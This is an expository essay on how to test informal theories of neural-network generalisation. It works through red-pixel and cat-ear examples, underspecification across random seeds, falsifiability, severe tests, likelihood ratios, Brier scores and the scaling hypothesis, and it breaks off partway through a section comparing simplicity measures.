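# Testing informal theories of how neural networks generalise beyond their training data

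## What a theory of generalisation has to predict

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs that were not part of its training. A theory of generalisation is an attempt to predict that behaviour from how the system was built and trained. Many theories about neural networks, the technology behind current image recognition and language models, are informal. Researchers state them in words and have no fixed procedure for deriving predictions about new cases. Whether such a theory can be right or wrong depends on what it is supposed to predict, which depends on what training determines and what it leaves open.

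### Training and the training distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the colour values of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, combines them, and applies a simple further operation. The last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each possible label. The arrangement of the layers is called the network's architecture. Every setting of the weights gives a different function, so training is a search for a good setting.

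Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the search with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The weights start at random values. A program runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. It then works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

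θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The procedure is called gradient descent. After very many repetitions, the network labels most or all of the training images correctly.

Those images came from the training distribution, which is the source of the examples together with how often it produces each kind. Classical theory assumes that future inputs will come from this same source, each independently of the others. Under that assumption, the trained network's error rate on examples kept out of training is a fair estimate of its error rate on future inputs.

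The assumption often fails. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on translated United Nations documents. New UN documents are an in-distribution test, but requests from ordinary users have colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs like these, which are unlike those its training distribution produces. Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve this problem without assumptions about the task, since arbitrary test data may have nothing to do with the training data.

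Generalisation is of practical interest largely because the people who rely on a network cannot test it on everything it will meet. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. The new scans differ a little from the old ones, so the diagnostic model gets worse and patients bear the consequences. Cross-validation, which usually means testing on data kept back from training, reveals only the shifts that the developer foresaw and included in the test data. A company that trains a self-driving car on some cities and sells it in others has a similar problem. Somebody has to judge what the system will do in untested conditions, and that judgement rests on a theory of generalisation, even if the theory is unwritten.

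### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a single pixel. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and does extremely well, but the top-left pixel of every training photograph happened to be red. The network must then classify a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers wanted the network to learn *x*, but it could equally have learned *x* XOR *y* ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1.

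| Photograph | Answer under the rule *x* | Answer under the rule *x* XOR *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

The training photographs cover only the top two rows, where the two rules agree. The rules disagree on both of the bottom rows. No number of extra photographs with red pixels would distinguish them, and neither would testing on photographs held back from the same collection, since those have red pixels too. Two yes-or-no quantities allow sixteen possible rules, and four of them fit the training photographs: the two in the table, one that answers "cat" whenever the pixel is yellow, and one that answers "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow.

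Aaronson and colleagues say that no one seriously expects a real network to start calling cats dogs because of one pixel. The example is useful because everyone is confident of the outcome, yet the theorems that computational learning theory produced in the 1980s do not justify that confidence, since they cover only test data from the training distribution. Aaronson and colleagues also judge the XOR rule and the ordinary rule to be nearly equally easy for a neural network to represent, so something other than the data must determine which one it learns.

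### What breaks the tie

That something is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. The term is old, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Mitchell's definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense has nothing to do with prejudice, and a learner without it could not generalise.

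An inductive bias can work by exclusion, where the architecture cannot express some rules. Exclusion seems to explain little of the bias in large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image collection with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. A network that can do this probably has an architecture that rules out little, so the bias must lie mostly in which of the available rules training tends to reach.

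An example small enough to work by hand shows how training can have such a tendency without anyone designing it in. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its training data consist of one example, with inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly. For the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) give outputs of 1, 2 and 0. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at (1, 1), because the two inputs in the training example are equal and so each step changes both weights by the same amount. This is an instance of a general result that Sterkenburg and colleagues report for linear models with at least as many features as examples: among all the perfect fits, gradient descent arrives at the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. But if the weights start at (1, −1), with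 the same data and step rule, gradient descent ends at (2, 0), and the output for the new input is 2 instead of 1.

So the starting weights are also part of the inductive bias, and this is true of full-sized networks too. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites work in which researchers kept an architecture fixed and optimised only its initial weights. The network could then learn new tasks from far less data than it needs with the usual random initial weights.

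This matters a great deal for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers of language systems commonly pretrain a network on a very large, general collection of text and then fine-tune it for a particular task, sometimes with only a few hundred labelled examples. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that pretraining produced, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data leaves out much of what determines how the fine-tuned model will generalise.

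Networks trained with the same architecture, data and procedure can still generalise differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the initial weights. On held-out ImageNet photographs the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9 per cent correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. On artificially brightened versions the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a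 poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

Fine-tuning did not remove the effect. D'Amour and colleagues also took ten models for detecting eye disease from retinal images, identical except for random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage, and tested them on images from a camera type absent from training. The models' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new images did not easily explain the extra variation. For two of the models, they plotted how well stated confidence matched actual outcomes. The two models' curves were nearly the same for the four camera types seen in training but differed for the new one.

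D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They separate this from the case where the training data favour the wrong rule, which has different remedies. The red pixel is an example of underspecification, because the data there are neutral. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification, roughly as the share of possible models that fit the available data but give different predictions on data from elsewhere.

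How much the seed matters for today's language models is less clear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Larger models diverged and then converged again late in training, while smaller ones did not reconverge. This gives some reason to expect larger models to behave more consistently across seeds. But similar next-token probabilities don't guarantee similar behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and D'Amour and colleagues still found wide variation between seeds on some altered photographs in an image network much larger than ResNet-50.

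### What counts as a prediction

A prediction about generalisation is a claim about how a network will behave, given its architecture, dataset, training procedure and a kind of new input. The training procedure includes the loss, the update rule and the initial weights. If the results depend on the random seed, the claim has to be about how most runs turn out or how much they vary.

Here is an example of such a claim for the red pixel, with invented numbers. Suppose we train twenty ResNet-50 networks from random initial weights on 20,000 cat and dog photographs with a red top-left pixel, until each labels 98 per cent of held-out photographs correctly. If we then turn that pixel yellow in a fresh batch from the same source, at least nineteen of the networks will still label more than 90 per cent correctly. Anyone with the photographs and a computer could test whether this claim is true.

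Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step, at least if they run the training themselves. They see complexity as the main obstacle to a theory. They want one that makes unambiguous quantitative statements and is explicit about where it stops applying. That standard is perhaps higher than necessary. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the textbook writers Hardt and Recht, who think that even a qualitative theory of generalisation may be useful. The red pixel example supports this, because to decide between *x* and *x* XOR *y* one needs to know only whether the network will be mostly right or mostly wrong on yellow-pixel photographs.

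Informal theories often fall short even of that. Several are on offer, as rival answers to the question of what a network will do where its training data stop:

- On the simplicity view, training finds the simplest rule that fits the data, and the network goes on applying it.
- On the shortcut view, the network relies on whichever easy cue went with the right answer in training, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the intended task.
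- Shard theory describes a trained system as a collection of learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in certain contexts, so that behaviour in a new situation depends on which of them it activates.
- According to the persona selection model, a language model has learned from text to imitate many characters, and later training mostly settles which of them it will play.
- Accounts of selected motives start from the fact that quite different aims can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour during training, and ask which of those aims training will have left in place.

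Each of these theories leaves out some of the required items. To use the persona selection model, we need to know which character training has selected and how that character would act in a situation its texts never describe. To use shard theory, we need a list of the shards and what triggers each one. The shortcut view, as stated, doesn't predict what happens when a stray red pixel changes colour, because the pixel was the same colour in every training photograph, of cats and dogs alike, and so was never a cue to the answer.

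The simplicity view looks better placed, since almost anyone would call *x* simpler than *x* XOR *y*, but which rule is simpler depends on how the rules are described. Aaronson and colleagues, who go on to prove a theorem for rules that depend on few features, illustrate this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green after that. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". The grue hypothesis seems needlessly complicated, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would need a date to define "green", and would find green the complicated one. In the same way, one can describe the space of possible classifiers so that *x* XOR *y* is the short, natural rule and *x* the contrived one. The simplicity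 view therefore makes a prediction about the yellow pixel only after someone has said which description counts for a network of this architecture, trained in this way. Until then, if the network learned the XOR rule, a defender could reply that it must have been the simpler rule in the network's own terms, and the theory would give no grounds for rejecting the reply.

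## Criteria for a testable explanation

A theory whose defenders can explain away any result, as those of the simplicity view can, will never fail a test. Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria for recognising theories with this defect, and for telling an informative test from an uninformative one. The differences between these criteria are easy to miss in the abstract, so it helps to apply them all to one claim. Suppose a researcher studies a network that labels photographs as cats or dogs, looks through its mistakes, and announces that "the network goes by the ears". (She, her claim and her results are invented.)

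### Falsifiability and operationalisation

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to know what distinguished Einstein's theory of relativity from Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he objected that psychoanalysis and Marxism could explain anything, because their advocates could always adjust the explanation after the event. Relativity, by contrast, ruled out some observations in advance. A theory is falsifiable in Popper's sense if some possible observation would contradict it. Whether a theory is falsifiable is separate from whether it is true or supported by good evidence.

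The claim that "the network goes by the ears" cannot be falsified until someone defines "goes by" in measurable terms. Suppose the researcher covers the ears in every test photograph and accuracy stays at 98 per cent. She can reply that the network goes by the ears when they are visible and uses something else when they are not. If accuracy drops to 90 per cent, or to 60, she can call either result a confirmation.

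Operationalisation means choosing a measurement to stand for a theoretical term. A researcher testing the claim that a network relies on ears to tell cats from dogs might edit 500 photographs of dogs so that each dog has a cat's ears, and define "relies on ears" as labelling more than 80 per cent of the edited photographs "cat". A result of 40 per cent would then refute the claim.

The stipulated measurement may not capture what the researcher meant. Perhaps the network combines the ears with the shape of the muzzle, and she would have called that "going by the ears" until she saw the 40 per cent. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bad score on a test with poor construct validity refutes the operationalised claim but is little evidence against the looser idea. It therefore matters that the researcher fixes the measurement,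 and agrees that it is fair, before she sees the result.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Suppose the result is 40 per cent. The prediction of 80 per cent depended on the claim about ears, but also on the assumptions that the network responds to pasted ears as it would to ordinary ones, that the edges of the pasted patch do not affect its output, and that the program counting the labels works. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that theories generally entail observations only together with auxiliary assumptions like these, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point, now usually called the Duhem–Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* illustrates it with Newton's laws, which predict what the night sky will look like only when combined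 with assumptions about the planets' positions, masses and velocities.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the optimisation process, the training data or some combination.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes justified. In 1919, two expeditions photographed a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported the theory and a third seemed to refute it. The astronomers discarded the third because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo regards this as legitimate, but another philosopher, Hudson, has argued that there was reason to question the astronomers' conclusion.

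Popper accepted an explanation for a failed prediction only if it could be tested independently. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if it explained away one difficulty and had no other testable consequences. If our researcher blames the network's errors on the edges of the pasted patches, she can test this by pasting one dog's ears onto another dog. If the edges are the problem, the network should do badly on these photographs too. If it labels 97 per cent of them "dog", the edges don't explain the errors, which again count against her claim.

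The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of science around such manoeuvres. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its members refuse to abandon, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. Refusing to abandon the core is reasonable as long as the programme is progressive, meaning that each adjustment leads to new predictions and some of them come true. Newton's programme was progressive because, for example, Halley used it to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its adjustments lead to no new predictions, or to ones that keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose advocates had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

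Popper's criterion applies to a theory at one moment, while Lakatos's applies to a series of theories over time. Lakatos's is probably the fairer standard for informal theories of generalisation, since people revise them as results come in. Under his criterion, a revision is progressive if it leads to a new prediction that is confirmed. "The network goes by the ears, except in spaniels" is a degenerating revision if its only support is that spaniels were the exception. It would be progressive if the researcher also predicted that the network would fail to follow the ears in other breeds with long hair over them, and that turned out to be true.

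### Prediction and accommodation

The researcher arrived at her claim by looking at the network's mistakes, so the mistakes naturally fit it. This is accommodation, which means fitting a theory to known results, and many philosophers hold that it supports a theory less than a successful prediction does. On the most common modern definition, a result counts as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if she knew about it. For example, Einstein knew of an oddity in Mercury's orbit but did not use it to build general relativity, so the oddity counts as novel.

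It is easy to invent a theory that fits known facts about neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) demonstrates this with a theory, invented as a joke, about double descent and grokking. In double descent, a network's error on test data falls, rises and then falls again as its number of parameters increases. In grokking, a network becomes good at test data only long after it has mastered its training data. Jeffares and van der Schaar took published examples of both, rounded the networks' parameters, and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance in both cases. They also proposed a mechanism, in which "hidden arithmetic symmetries" in the data favour prime-valued weights. They argue that fit to the original data cannot show whether such a theory is any good, because countless absurd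 theories fit just as well.

The reason prediction should count for more is not obvious, since the logical relation between theory and evidence is the same whichever came first. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one man watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds "heads" as his guess for the hundredth. Another man writes down the same list before the coin is tossed, and his first 99 entries turn out to be right. The lists and the evidence are identical, but most people would trust the second man far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so he very probably has some reliable method.

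On this account, prediction matters as a sign of something else. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that in ordinary science it is a sign that the researcher has avoided overfitting, which means fitting the accidental noise in the data along with the real pattern. On this view, accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A researcher who considers three body parts and has 5,000 mistakes to examine runs little risk of overfitting. If she tries hundreds of possible features on thirty mistakes, she will almost certainly find one that fits.

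Ordinary statistics supports the idea that accommodation can be harmless. Somebody who draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the proportion of black tickets has built the hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data support it well. But this works because everybody already accepts the background theory of how draws from an urn behave. The philosopher John Worrall points out that when a core theory leaves a quantity open, results used to fix that quantity do not support the core. Suppose the researcher's core theory is that networks like hers go by a single body part, without specifying which. Finding that the ears fit best specifies the part, but gives no reason to believe that the networks go by only one. The simplicity view similarly leaves the measure of simplicity open, so a result used to choose the measure cannot also count as evidence that networks prefer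 simple rules.

Scientists seem to care about the difference between prediction and accommodation. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss an imaginary scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she already had. Her deception seems to undercut the results, plausibly because she is claiming more support than accommodation provides. Dellsén (2021), however, argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated, presumably because a scientist with no prediction at stake has less reason to cheat. This is a fair reason to trust accommodated data, but it adds little support for the prime-number theory, whose data are genuine.

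### Severe tests and weak predictions

Mayo thinks that people value novel predictions for their severity as tests. A test is more severe the more likely the hypothesis would be to fail it if the hypothesis were false. Severity therefore depends on the rival explanations, whereas falsifiability can be defined without them. Suppose the researcher predicts that accuracy will fall when she covers the ears with black squares. The prediction is falsifiable, since accuracy might not fall. But black squares might also reduce the accuracy of a network that relied on the muzzle, so her claim that the network relies on the ears would probably pass even if it were false. The composites with cat's ears are a more severe test, because a network that relied on the muzzle would still output "dog".

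A test can be severe even when its data are not novel. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages the test scores of everyone in a class and hypothesises that the result is the class average. The hypothesis passes a maximally severe test, even though she constructed it from the same scores, because they could hardly have fitted it if it were false. Searching through many possibilities, by contrast, can make a test less severe. Mayo discusses a study that looked for correlations between many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely by chance. If our researcher tests 20 irrelevant features, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reporting a feature that passed as though it were the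 only one tested would overstate the severity of the test.

A theory can also pass a test too easily if it predicts only the direction of a difference, such as that one group will score higher than another. The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in a 1967 paper on theory testing in psychology and physics. In psychology almost everything is slightly connected with everything else, so the true difference is almost never exactly zero. With enough subjects, a researcher will detect a difference in one direction or the other, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting the right one. Better measurement therefore makes the test easier to pass, whereas in physics, where theories commonly predict a particular value, it makes the test harder because the measured value must fall within a narrower range.

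Meehl's argument applies closely to research on neural networks. Running a network on a hundred thousand photographs takes little compute, and with a sample that size even a difference of half a percentage point is easy to distinguish from chance. A prediction that covering the ears lowers accuracy has better than even odds before the test, because covering almost any part of a photograph lowers it. A prediction that covering the ears lowers accuracy by 20 to 30 points, while covering an equal area elsewhere on the head lowers it by less than 5, would be hard to get right by luck.

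### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that falsifiability is not enough, because a bad explanation can make testable predictions. In a Greek myth, for example, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone is away with Hades. The myth implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which the reversed seasons in Australia refute. But a believer could have replaced any of the characters, or the whole story about the visit, without altering the predictions. Deutsch calls the modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, hard to vary because changing its details, such as the tilt, would change the seasons it predicts.

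Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn this into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

An explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true and k(E) measures how complex E is. This means that no small edit to E increases the score. If we use base-2 logarithms and measure complexity in bits, adding a clause that takes 10 bits to state increases the score only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable.

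The formula has two weaknesses. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the score unchanged, so the formula excludes the myth only if it requires a strict maximum. The complexity measure also depends on the language of description, which is Goodman's "grue" problem again. The informal idea is still useful. If the researcher explains her result by saying that ears are important for recognising animals, she could have said the same of muzzles or tails. Suppose instead she shows that in the training photographs the ears are nearly always visible and differ sharply between the two classes, while muzzles are often hidden or blurred. Then she cannot substitute muzzles without contradicting facts about the photographs. Her explanation also implies that a network trained on photographs with the ears cropped out will rely on a different feature.

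Ayonrinde and Jaburi work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. They want criteria for it because two research groups had analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid and contradicted each other. They first set four conditions that an explanation must meet to be valid at all. It must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and be falsifiable. Then they list virtues for choosing between valid explanations. Besides being hard to vary, these include the following:

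| Virtue | Meaning | For the claim about ears |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The explanation concentrates its predictions on few outcomes | It gives a narrow range for the share of composites labelled "cat" |
| Simplicity | The explanation is short, or posits few things | It needs no separate clause for each breed |
| Unification | One explanation connects many different observations | It covers the mistakes, the composites and the covered ears together |
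| Fruitfulness | The explanation succeeds on data its author did not have | It holds for foxes and wolves, which the network never saw |
| Lawfulness | The explanation appeals to general principles | It follows from a rule about which features any such network learns |

No explanation needs every virtue, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Accuracy alone is not enough, as they show with what they call the straightforward explanation, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input. This record meets all four conditions and is perfectly accurate, but it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing new.

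Requiring a causal chain makes sense for claims about a network's internals. It would be too strict for theories of generalisation, because a theory could predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs very well without describing any mechanism. But without a mechanism, it is harder to judge how far from the tested cases the predictions will hold.

### Scoring theories with probabilities

Many theories of generalisation make some outcomes likely without ruling the others out, so a single failure should count against them without refuting them. Probabilities can be used to measure how strongly a result counts for or against a theory. Suppose the researcher now forecasts that three newly trained networks will each pass the composite test, with a probability of 0.9 for each. A sceptic who thinks the claim about ears is worthless gives each a probability of 0.5. All three networks pass. The researcher's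 forecasts imply a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 for this result, and the sceptic's imply 0.5³ = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 0.729/0.125, or about 5.8 to 1 in the researcher's favour.

Then a fourth network fails. She had given failure a probability of 0.1 and the sceptic had given it 0.5, so her lead shrinks by a factor of five, to about 1.2 to 1. One failure has nearly wiped out three successes. Successes support a theory when its predictions are confident enough that a failure would count heavily against it. If she had given every outcome 0.5, as the sceptic did, no result would have changed the odds between them.

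The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour one theory over the other. Multiplying it by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. Someone who began by thinking the sceptic four times as likely to be right would favour the researcher by about 1.5 to 1 after the three successes and the sceptic by about 3.4 to 1 after the failure. (Popper would have rejected this approach, since he denied that evidence could make a theory probable.) Multiplying the probabilities of the separate results assumes that, under each theory, one network's result carries no information about the next. This is doubtful if all the networks learned from the same photographs, and three successes may then be little stronger evidence than one.

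The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can be used to assess a forecaster without comparing her to another. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The researcher's three successes each have a squared difference of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Her failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, which raises her average over the four forecasts from 0.01 to 0.21.

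| Probability stated each time | Likelihood ratio against the sceptic, three successes | After the failure | Brier score, three successes | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.245 |

The bottom row shows that the two measures can disagree. A forecaster who had said 0.99 each time would still have a slightly better Brier score than the sceptic after the failure, but the likelihood ratio would be more than 6 to 1 against her. The squared error can never exceed 1, whereas the penalty in the likelihood ratio has no limit. A theory that gives an outcome zero probability is refuted if that outcome occurs, which is Popper's falsification as an extreme case. Neither measure rewards overstating confidence in the long run. If an event happens 70 per cent of the time, always forecasting 0.7 gives an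 average Brier score of 0.21, and always forecasting certainty gives 0.30.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis, a prominent idea in AI, shows how hard the criteria can be to apply. It is the claim that general learning algorithms become more capable as developers give them more computing power, data and parameters. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) splits the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version and concludes that only one of them is falsifiable.

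The weak version concerns the loss on held-out test data, which it relates to the computing power used in training by a power law:

L = aCᵏ

One hypothesis is that L = aC^k, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and k are constants, with k negative. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early work in which k ranged from −0.07 to −0.35 across tasks. At −0.07, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 15 per cent, and at −0.35 by about 55 per cent. The hypothesis is falsifiable because the curve might flatten, and it makes precise predictions once the constants are fixed. A curve with two adjustable constants will pass through almost any two measurements, so a test needs at least three. Engineers run this test whenever they use small training runs to plan a large one.

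Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak version of the hypothesis uninteresting, because people care about loss mainly for what it implies about abilities. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. They take "emerge" to mean that an ability appears sharply and unpredictably, so the strong version does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a larger model has no new ability, a believer can expect one from the next model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the strong version is unfalsifiable in its current form.

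The way an ability is measured can also mislead. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent jumps in arithmetic ability disappeared when they changed how they scored the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently, it answers about 3 per cent of questions correctly. At 70 per cent per token the figure is 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 59 per cent, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in correct answers. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that the striking appearance of grokking also often depends on plotting accuracy instead of loss.

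Construct validity is also a problem. In humans, scores on different reasoning tests correlate, which gives psychologists some confidence that the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody has shown a comparable pattern in language models, so an IQ score for a model is close to meaningless.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) addresses a question that the strong version of the argument leaves unanswered, which is whether a larger model will succeed at a task when current models can only guess. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By fine-tuning small models on varying amounts of data and extrapolating, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. They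 tested this on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so the outcomes were known in advance.

It suggests that the unfalsifiability came from building unpredictability into the definition. A prediction of when an ability will appear can be proved wrong if it specifies a task, a test and a scale. But this method cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism still applies to such abilities.

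### Whether ideas must be testable to be useful

Some scientists think this emphasis on testing is misplaced, especially in a young field. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, four researchers debate the question for neuroscience. Their moderator, Grace Lindsay, limits the debate to theories that are untestable in principle, for instance because their key terms are vague or keep shifting. She excludes theories that are untestable only in practice, because the necessary data are out of reach. Many claims about future AI are of this second kind.

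Cian O'Donnell argues that an untestable theory is useful if it helps people think of the next experiment, and he hopes that the most useful theories will prevail over time. Lindsay asks how to tell in advance which of two untestable theories will lead to better experiments. One tentative suggestion she receives is to prefer the theory that would explain the widest range of known facts. This criterion is risky because Popper was suspicious of psychoanalysis for explaining such a wide range.

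The participants' main example is the free energy principle, according to which the brain constantly minimises a quantity that balances the accuracy of its model of the world against the model's complexity. David Barack does not mind that the principle is untestable, "so long as it is joined to a part that makes testable empirical predictions". By the end, the participants prefer to call such ideas frameworks. Shard theory may also be a framework, more a language for describing trained systems than a theory about them.

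Barack's condition is close to Lakatos's view of the hard core, and it seems right, but it is too easy to satisfy. Anyone can attach a testable prediction to a framework, even if the prediction does not follow from it. Stephanie Palmer's experience suggests also checking whether a standard model explains the result equally well. She and her colleagues found that cells in the retina carried close to the maximum possible information about what the eye would see next. Reviewers were hostile. She then tested whether the standard textbook model of these cells, fitted to the same stimuli, would do as well, which would have made the grander idea unnecessary. It did not, and the work became much easier to publish.

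To be testable, an informal idea about how networks generalise must yield a prediction about a particular network and a particular kind of unfamiliar input. The prediction has to differ from what a competent researcher would have expected without the idea. Someone other than the idea's inventor should also be able to derive the prediction, because otherwise a success may show only that the inventor has good intuitions about networks.

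## The claim that networks learn the simplest rule

Testing the claim that networks learn the simplest rule requires a measure of simplicity. Researchers have used several, including the length of the shortest program that computes a rule, the number of inputs the rule depends on, how rapidly its output changes as the input changes, and the share of a network's possible weight settings that compute it. These measures often agree, but when they disagree, the claim can be true on one measure and false on another.

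### Four measures on one example

Suppose a network has to predict whether a lamp is lit from the positions of an odd number of switches. In its two training examples, the lamp is lit with every switch on and dark with every switch off. Many rules fit both examples, including a one-switch rule (the lamp is lit when switch 1 is on), a majority rule (lit when more than half the switches are on) and an odd rule (lit when an odd number of switches are on).

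| Switches that are on | One-switch rule | Majority rule | Odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | lit | lit | lit |
| None | dark | dark | dark |
| Switch 1 only | lit | dark | lit |
| All except the last | lit | lit | dark |

The bottom two rows are outside the training data, and the answers there would show which of the three rules a network had learned.

If simplicity means using the fewest inputs, the one-switch rule is the simplest, since the other two depend on every switch. The theorem by Aaronson and colleagues uses this kind of simplicity. This criterion does not determine which switch the network will use, because a rule based on switch 2 fits just as well.

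Frequency is a measure borrowed from signal processing. Long, slow waves are enough to build a smooth curve, while a jagged one needs short, fast waves as well. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, define a function's complexity as the average frequency of its waves, with larger waves counting for more:

C(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

Here k is a frequency and f̃(k) is the size of the wave at that frequency. The counterpart for switches is the number of single flips that would change the answer, averaged over every possible setting of the panel. On a panel of three switches, the one-switch rule scores 1 and the odd rule scores 3. The majority rule scores 1.5, because either of two single flips would change the answer when the vote is split, and none would when it is unanimous. So the one-switch rule is also the simplest of the three by frequency.

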